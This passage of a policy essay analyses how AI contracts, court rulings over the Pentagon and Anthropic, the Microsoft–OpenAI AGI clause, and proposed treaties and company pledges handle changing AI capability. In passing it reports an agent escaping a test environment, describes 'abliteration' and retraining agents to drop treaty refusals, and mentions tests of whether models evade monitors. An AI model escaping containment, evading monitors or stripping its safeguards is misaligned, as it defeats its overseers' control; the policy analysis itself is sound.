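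The supplier keeps its limits against a government with these powers only if it is confident that the courts will protect it, or if it values the limits far more than the contract. Anthropic told the Pentagon that dropping its limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", so it may have valued them more than anything it could realistically lose. It may also have expected to win in court, or to gain customers and staff who admired the refusal. Its decision alone doesn't show which of these reasons mattered most.

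### How the two rulings fit together

Hegseth applied the supply chain label under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court, as the law firm Jones Walker explains. The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was therefore not reviewing Judge Lin's decision when it reached a different result a month later.

| Government measure | Court that heard the challenge | Result |
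|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to all federal agencies | Federal district court in California | Judge Lin blocked agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Federal district court in California | Judge Lin blocked it |
| Label under section 3252, a law on sensitive military systems | Federal district court in California | Judge Lin struck it down |
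| Label under a 2018 law on supply chain security | D.C. Circuit | Judges upheld it by 2 to 1 |

Judge Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She relied partly on the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused the company of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael, in his memo justifying the label, had complained of Anthropic's hostility in the press. She also found that the Pentagon had changed its explanation, first warning that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation and later arguing that the company might tamper with a future version.

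The D.C. Circuit ruled on 25 September that the Pentagon had "ample support" for excluding Claude under the 2018 law. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of Anthropic's views on regulating AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Gregory Katsas warned that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail (quoted in Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

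In practice, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, including its contractors' work on its systems. It cannot stop those contractors from using Claude in unrelated work, and other agencies don't have to obey Trump's order. The two rulings are legally compatible because they concern different measures, but the judges disagreed about why the government acted.

The two courts also read the history differently. The D.C. Circuit noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Judge Lin discussed one such episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It arose because the agency was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix it. Unlike a usage policy, refusals learned in training can make a model stop working, so a military customer has good reason to fear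 unexpected refusals even if it has no objection to the written limits.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The government has separately appealed Judge Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

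Even a complete court victory would not restore Anthropic's deployment limits, because the courts can't make the Pentagon accept them. Judge Lin stressed that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes. The courts can restore some of the business Anthropic would have had without a deal. If the September ruling stands, other suppliers will also have to consider that the Pentagon can treat insisting on deployment limits as a security risk.

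### What OpenAI's contract seems to allow

OpenAI says it obtained limits much like those Anthropic wanted. Its spokesperson told The Intercept that its signed agreement rules out using its AI for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions. The Intercept sued the government for the contracts and received more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's 27 February amendment.

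Two of the documents indicate that the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimise how often its model refused military requests. OpenAI and the Pentagon both replied that these were drafts the government had released by mistake, and that the final contract contained no such provision. The Intercept disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI in a separate copyright case. If the drafts are genuine, they show what the Pentagon wanted but not what OpenAI accepted. The request would fit the fear of unexpected refusals that later persuaded the D.C. Circuit. Even if a contract keeps its written bans, the supplier can train the model to refuse less, and the bans then depend more on the military's own restraint.

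If OpenAI's account is accurate, the Pentagon accepted roughly the same limits from OpenAI that it had punished Anthropic for demanding. The wording may explain this. A ban on surveillance that is already illegal is consistent with "all lawful uses", whereas Anthropic wanted a ban that went further than the law. The Pentagon may also have objected less to the limits than to Anthropic's public campaign for them, as Judge Lin concluded. Or OpenAI may have had good timing. The Pentagon badly needed a replacement on the day it dropped Claude, which gave OpenAI more leverage than it had before or has had since. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the deal "definitely rushed", which could have led to careless terms but could also have made the Pentagon more willing to accept limits.

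The agreements in May probably reduced any advantage OpenAI had that day, since the Pentagon now had several companies to choose from. But in at least one of those agreements, the Pentagon still accepted language on human oversight of missions in which AI acts with some autonomy, according to a person who described it to The Commercial Dispatch. So competition between suppliers may weaken limits without eliminating them, particularly when the military would want some of those limits anyway.

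Other terms in OpenAI's contract could strengthen its position over time. The February amendment provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including in combat commands, which could make the company harder to replace. The engineers might also see more of how the military uses the model than Anthropic could. But all four companies that signed in July 2025 promised to brief the Pentagon on where AI was heading, which helps it judge how soon it could replace any of them.

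Employees are another possible source of leverage. The Miami Herald reported that in the week of the May agreements, hundreds of Google workers sent their chief executive a letter urging him to keep the company's AI out of classified work. Google signed its agreement anyway. This counts against the idea that AI researchers could set limits by refusing to work on some projects, but signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than walking out and puts less pressure on the company.

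### The clause that ended Microsoft's rights at AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft tried to plan for AI progress in their contract. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI intended to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) traces how the companies tried to define AGI.

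OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI and Microsoft could argue for years over "most" and "outperform" in a contract, though the definition may be good enough for describing an aim. In 2023 they reportedly adopted a financial test, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI once it had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in all. Whether a system can generate that much profit is still a forecast, which also depends on prices, competitors and the cost of computing.

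In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They also agreed that Microsoft's right to access OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first.

OpenAI and Microsoft said in February 2026 that the definition and the process had not changed, but they apparently abandoned both two months later. Under the amendment that Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

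| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology | Last until AGI | End now |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Exclusive until AGI | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| OpenAI's sales through other cloud companies | Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, has exclusive rights to OpenAI's programming interface until AGI | Allowed for all products, though they normally appear on Azure first |
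| Who decides whether OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI declares it, and experts verify it | Nobody needs to |

### How a trigger changes leverage before anyone reaches it

Microsoft would have started losing leverage long before a panel met. In a hypothetical example, its rights are worth $10 billion a year for up to five years, but end early if OpenAI reaches AGI. For simplicity, OpenAI can reach AGI only at the end of a year.

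| Chance of AGI each year | Expected length of Microsoft's rights | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 years | $45 billion |
| 20% | 3.4 years | $34 billion |
| 50% | 1.9 years | $19 billion |

If both companies thought AGI was unlikely, Microsoft would want about four and a half guaranteed years in return for giving up its uncertain rights. If they came to think AGI had a 50% chance of arriving each year, Microsoft should settle for two. OpenAI could therefore get better terms from the change in expectations alone, without declaring AGI. A company in Microsoft's position should try to exchange the AGI trigger for a fixed end date before AGI comes to seem more likely.

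The companies could also disagree about the odds. If Microsoft thought the yearly chance was 50% and OpenAI thought it was 5%, any guaranteed period between 1.9 and 4.5 years would seem good to both. If their beliefs were reversed, no guaranteed period would satisfy both. So the April amendment does not show whether either company believes AGI is close. They may have agreed to drop the clause because they held different views, or because both disliked having so much money depend on one decision.

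As the AGI trigger neared, OpenAI would also have gained by declaring AGI early, and Microsoft by disputing it. An expert panel makes a false declaration harder, but with billions of dollars at stake, the panel's decision would probably have led to a lawsuit. A fixed date, such as 2032, avoids this dispute because it needs no interpretation.

### Why the companies chose dates

Microsoft said the amendment offered greater predictability, a plausible but incomplete explanation. OpenAI had also agreed to buy large amounts of computing from Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Microsoft had hinted that it might dispute the deal (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). The companies may have rewritten the contract mainly to settle this more immediate conflict, and removed the AGI clause in the same revision.

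Microsoft and OpenAI each gave something up. Microsoft lost exclusivity that could have lasted until AGI, but it no longer has to share revenue with OpenAI, and it keeps its licence through 2032 however capable OpenAI's models become. OpenAI can sell through any cloud company without first proving that it has built AGI. Microsoft also remains a major shareholder, so it recovers part of whatever it concedes if OpenAI does well. The Pentagon had no such stake in Anthropic. Microsoft could threaten to sue OpenAI but, unlike the Pentagon, could not order other companies to stop dealing with the AI company it was negotiating with.

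The new terms still depend indirectly on AI progress. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue up to an undisclosed total, according to the news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. If that cap were $40 billion, the payments would stop after another $200 billion in revenue, and better models that brought in revenue faster would end them sooner. The cap works somewhat like the old trigger, except that accountants can measure revenue, and each extra dollar makes only a small difference until OpenAI reaches the cap.

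Fixed dates also have drawbacks. If OpenAI builds AGI in 2028, Microsoft will hold a licence to it for four more years at a price the companies set when the licence's value was much less certain. If progress stalls, OpenAI will have surrendered a clause that was worth little anyway. Dates therefore protect the party that would lose from fast progress, which was Microsoft under the old clause. A union could likewise ask for payments until a fixed year instead of protections that depend on whether synthetic performers have become "good enough". But the two companies were dividing money and licences, and a date is a poor substitute for a trigger when the purpose is safety, because a restriction on autonomous weapons shouldn't end in 2030 if the models are still unreliable then.

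### What partly secret contracts can show

The Pentagon reopened Anthropic's limits in the first year of a fixed-term contract, so a fixed term does not always keep a customer from reopening them. Years of work on a definition of AGI also failed to produce one that OpenAI and Microsoft wanted to keep. But two disputes can't show how often customers reopen AI contracts or how often suppliers give way. Anthropic's negotiations are public mainly because it sued. A supplier that quietly dropped its limits would have left no court record, so the public evidence probably overrepresents refusals.

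Some of the contract terms are not public. The Intercept has OpenAI's contract for classified networks but is still waiting for the other companies' equivalent contracts. The Pentagon has not disclosed what it pays the companies that signed in May, and an official told reporters that some of them did not yet have formal contracts, according to the Miami Herald. Reporters know about the $100 billion definition of AGI only from documents that OpenAI had given to investors.

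Even complete contracts would not show whether the military obeys them. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that Congress and the public often cannot see whether military AI use stays within legal and other limits. Suppliers may not know either. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic has no access to the scores. An inspector with security clearance could check the scores for signs of forbidden uses without giving the company a say in military operations.

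## Proposed AI treaties and company limits: how they handle time

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would limit how capable AI may become, rather than what people do with it, as the Hollywood and Pentagon contracts do. The limits would come from treaties or from promises by AI companies. Most of the proposals have no end date. They tie the limits to a condition, usually that people can keep a more capable system under control, so someone has to decide when developers have met it.

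### A treaty to halt superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expect superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they draft a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt AI progress until someone can build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. The halt would have to cover every country, because they estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that someone else would catch up within a couple of years if both stopped.

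The coalition would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B each took four or five times as many. Training that used between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility, but people could keep using existing models.

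These thresholds would soon need lowering, because better training methods produce the same capability with less computing. Suppose the computing needed falls to a third each year. After three years, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would match one that needs 27 times as many today. After just over four years, the coalition would have to lower its ban from 10²⁴ to 10²² operations to hold capability steady. Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research on training methods, which would slow these improvements if members obeyed.

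Article XIV of MIRI's draft treaty makes some terms much easier to change than others. A technical secretariat can revise definitions and methods in at least seven articles if a majority of the treaty's Executive Council agrees. That presumably includes the thresholds, since Scher and colleagues want them to be adjustable once the agreement is in force. Any change to an article's purpose or to the voting rules needs an amendment. A third of the member states must support considering it, and a single vote against defeats it. If the Council recommends an amendment, it passes unless a state rejects it within 90 days. The members also meet every three years to review the treaty.

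The unanimity rule protects a declining party, because no later majority can weaken the treaty's purpose without that party's consent. The simpler procedure for changing thresholds protects it less well. Scher and colleagues would start the Council with only the United States and China, so a majority would require both votes, and either country could block the lowering of an outdated threshold. Adding members would end that veto, but a great power that lost an important vote might leave.

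Scher and colleagues propose using benefits and sanctions to get reluctant countries to join, and suppressing AI development outside the agreement if it becomes a threat. A member that left would presumably face the same treatment. That might deter most countries from leaving, but probably not the United States or China, because the coalition would need their strength to punish anyone else.

### Why a leading state might refuse

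Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up America's lead in AI. How much the United States would sacrifice depends on what would happen to that lead without the agreement. In the summer of 2026, the best Chinese model was about five points behind on Epoch AI's index, or roughly four months at the recent pace. If the gap keeps closing, the United States is the declining party, and a halt would only take away a lead it would soon have lost anyway. It would give up far more as the rising party, which it would be if AI speeds up AI research so much that a small lead becomes overwhelming.

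A leading state may also fear the inspections. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers published by RAND, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) broadly agree that traditional arms control suits AGI badly. In one paper, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that armies and ordinary businesses use much the same AI, so inspectors would need access to a country's military and economic secrets. The state with the best AI has the most to lose, because a rival could learn from the inspections how to catch up, then leave the treaty stronger than when it joined.

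Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies. Its members would adopt distinct hardware, watermarks or safety protocols so that outsiders could tell military AI from civilian AI. Companies might join to keep access to valuable markets. A leading state could accept this more easily than a halt because it would keep its lead, but the cartel would therefore do little for a state that was falling behind.

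Another argument for refusal is that slowing down could be dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest risk is a long period when nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage disagrees, because competitors in a hurry cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, and a state close to a decisive advantage would have good reason to hide how close it was.

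James Fearon, whose models explain why declining states may fight, doubts in the same collection that AI could produce such an advantage over a nuclear power. A lagging state could use decoys and other ways of delivering its weapons, and the attacker could never test its plan in real conditions. If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons limit how bad a lagging state's disagreement point can become. The lagging state could refuse harsh terms more safely, and the leading state would gain less from refusing limits. But Karl Mueller warns that leaders act on what they believe, so one who wrongly fears that a rival is about to win could still attack.

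### AI agents that obey a treaty

Once a government has millions of AI agents, inspectors could hardly check everything they do. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, suggests building compliance into the agents themselves. They would follow their government's instructions but refuse any action that violates a designated treaty. Two states could agree, for example, that none of their agents would attack the other's critical infrastructure. The proposal covers agents that states deploy and leaves private companies' agents for later.

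A declining party would benefit most if the agents could make a leading state keep its promises to share the gains from AI. The article lists the difficulty of enforcing such promises later as one of the main obstacles to AI treaties.

However, agents trained to obey the treaty would not bind a state that can retrain them. The state could retrain them to ignore the treaty, or keep a second set of agents that had never learned it. Removing a model's refusals can take much less work than training the model. Developers of open models already contend with "abliteration", editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests. A government that holds its agents' weights could do the same.

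The design could still make inspection easier. Inspectors could check that the agents in use are the approved ones, perhaps by comparing a digital fingerprint of their weights, instead of following what every agent does. This would expose fewer secrets, which partly answers Vaynman and Volpe's objection. But inspectors would have to visit often and know where all the agents were running. If they came every three months, a state could switch agents just after a visit and use the unapproved ones for almost three months before the next inspection.

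Treaty-following agents would restrain individual officials better than they would restrain the state as a whole. If a general ordered a forbidden cyberattack, the agents would refuse, and the general would have to persuade whoever controls their training to help. That would make a breach harder to carry out secretly. The agents could therefore make a state more likely to comply while the treaty was in force, but if the treaty allowed withdrawal on three months' notice, they could lawfully do everything it had banned as soon as the notice ran out.

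### Promises by AI companies

A company can limit itself without waiting for a treaty, but it can also drop the limit more easily. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safety measures. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and nobody else had to agree because nobody else was a party to them. A company that pauses alone loses ground to its competitors, so the promise was probably easy to keep while a pause seemed remote and much harder once one seemed possible.

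Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since held back temporarily. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a test environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). In late November, Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks, according to Faisal (2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). A company can survive a six-week delay much more easily than an open-ended one, so these episodes don't show that either would accept a long halt.

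In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), governments and companies promised on 9 November to create a common framework for evaluating advanced models and to give faster warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promised to build ways of shutting down models under their control. The full text, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), contains no deadlines, no term and no common limit on capability. Developers will support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them room to refuse.

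That version lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies, and noted that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacked means of enforcement. Most of the governments that signed have few leading AI companies, so their leverage comes largely from controlling access to their markets. They would do better to use that leverage before their economies depend on the models. The declaration gives them no way to do so, though its incident reports could help them see how fast AI is changing.

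Three weeks later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on capability in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. AI companies would agree on how far superintelligence could exceed human ability, and would pass each threshold only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Constantin points out that the essay doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

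In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair if the companies decide when a limit should move, but too harsh if someone independent does. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had called for an international body that could slow AI development, a few days after Anthropic called for the option to pause, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. Such a body could decide when limits should move if governments created one and gave it real powers.

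### What should the limit measure?

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is another way to express pretraining loss, which falls as the model's predictions improve during the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies set common limits using loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

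Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's own losses and offering to work on shared measures. But Kaplan objected to basing a limit on loss because it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. Faisal reports the figures Kaplan used, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

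| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A rule that banned losses below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. o3 also scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, a gap equal to more than a year and a half of progress at the recent pace. Kaplan also warns that a cap on pretraining could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. A common loss limit would be hard to set because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

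Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so it may favour measures that would constrain it less, but the comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 is hard to dismiss. Kaplan would replace the single cap with a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results. Using several measures would make each harder to exploit on its own, but would also give the companies more to disagree about.

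### Four ways to handle time

An agreement can change its limits on a set date, tie them to a capability threshold, have the parties review them regularly, or make them permanent. The table shows how a party gaining bargaining power might defeat each approach.

| Device | It games the measure | It hides its progress | It leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | It can't change the calendar | It prepares in secret for the day the limit ends | It has little reason to leave just before the end |
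| Capability threshold | It improves whatever the score misses | The threshold never takes effect | It leaves when the threshold starts to bind |
| Regular review | The others can change the measure, unless it has a veto | The others review false information | It can threaten to leave at every review |
| Permanent limit | It has unlimited time to get around the wording | Inspectors can never stop looking | It has to leave openly and take the blame |

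The side that gains bargaining power as AI improves can get around a threshold by testing its model in a way that lowers the score, for instance without the adapter that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on unfamiliar games. A fixed date avoids this problem but stays the same even if AI progress is faster or slower than expected. If the best models outside a two-year limit improved by 14 points a year, they would be 28 points better when it ended, or 56 points better if progress were twice as fast.

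Companies could also hide a lot of progress. Kaplan's charts included three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curves, revealing three powerful internal models"). The November model scored well above Anthropic's best released model, so a treaty that relied on public models would have been out of date. Outsiders could see this only because Anthropic chose to publish the results.

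Auditors can look inside a company, but they may not be able to show its rivals what they found. METR, a group that evaluates AI, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had removed material. If several companies agreed on a limit, each would therefore have to trust the auditor's judgement about the others.

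Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan that would partly make that possible. The company plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations about as much access as its own risk teams have. The evaluators would track how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. But this is one company's plan, and the company could presumably withdraw the access if it decided to break a limit.

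Capability thresholds and waiting periods affect competitors' positions differently. If one company is four months ahead of another and both have to stop at the same capability score, the leader stops first and its rival catches up four months later. If both instead have to wait 60 days before using a new model for research, the leader keeps its four-month lead. Leaders should therefore find a waiting period easier to accept than a threshold, while companies that are falling behind should prefer the threshold. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed a waiting period of this kind, though Faisal doesn't give the number of days.

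This also makes a leader likely to abandon a threshold just when it matters. The leader gives up nothing by belonging to the agreement until it reaches the limit, but then it loses a month of its lead for each month it has to wait. A long notice period would help, because the leader would know that the others could remove their own limits before it got far ahead.

MIRI's draft combines an open-ended halt with thresholds and regular reviews, but whichever of the two main powers gains from an outdated threshold can block a change. The treaty could remove this advantage by cutting the threshold by two-thirds each year unless the Council voted to stop it. The rising party could then no longer loosen the limit by doing nothing and would need the other's consent. If methods improved more slowly than expected, the threshold would become too strict, but both powers would then have a reason to correct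 it.

### The case for acting early

Scher and colleagues argue that delay could make a halt impossible to enforce, because AI may start to improve itself quickly, chips may spread to more places, and more companies may learn to make them. Even the rule on sixteen chips would weaken. Sixteen H100s running for a year at half their peak speed can perform about 2.5 × 10²³ operations, a sixteenth of what it took to train DeepSeek-R1. If the computing needed to train such a model again fell by two-thirds each year, a group with sixteen H100s could start training an equally good one about two and a half years from now, without needing a monitored facility.

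As in Forethought's example, a deal is also worth more while neither side knows who will win. The leading companies say they want some form of shared limit, but that willingness may disappear if one of them gets far ahead. However, Scher and colleagues admit that governments don't yet have the political will for the agreement they propose. An early limit can be politically unachievable even when it is the only enforceable one. In that case, the best anyone can do may be to prepare a draft for a later crisis.

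### The case that early limits will miss

Negotiators who act early have to guess which systems will be dangerous. A cap on pretraining set before reasoning models appeared would have missed o1 and o3. As Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains, the same amount of computing adds more capability at some stages of training than at others, so a limit on total computing can also pick out the wrong models.

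Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run. Many took far fewer, 机器之心 reports. Lawmakers had already used 10²⁶ as a threshold, including in California's SB 53, so a rule that covers only single runs above that size would miss most of the company's recent models.

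MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations leaves much more room for error, but it would also forbid new models that are no more capable than some people already use safely. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think setting the threshold too high is much more dangerous. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction, which they say many experts expect, would be unacceptable. Someone who thinks the risk is far lower would give more weight to the lost medicines and other benefits.

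A mistaken early limit does most harm when it is hard to correct. If the rising party can veto any change, it will keep a limit that misses its best systems and demand concessions before fixing it. The others may also believe they are protected and stop looking for a better limit. But if a technical body can change the measure without that party's consent, and inspectors are already in place, the same mistake might last only months. Building an inspection system after a dangerous model appears would probably take much longer than changing a number in an existing one.
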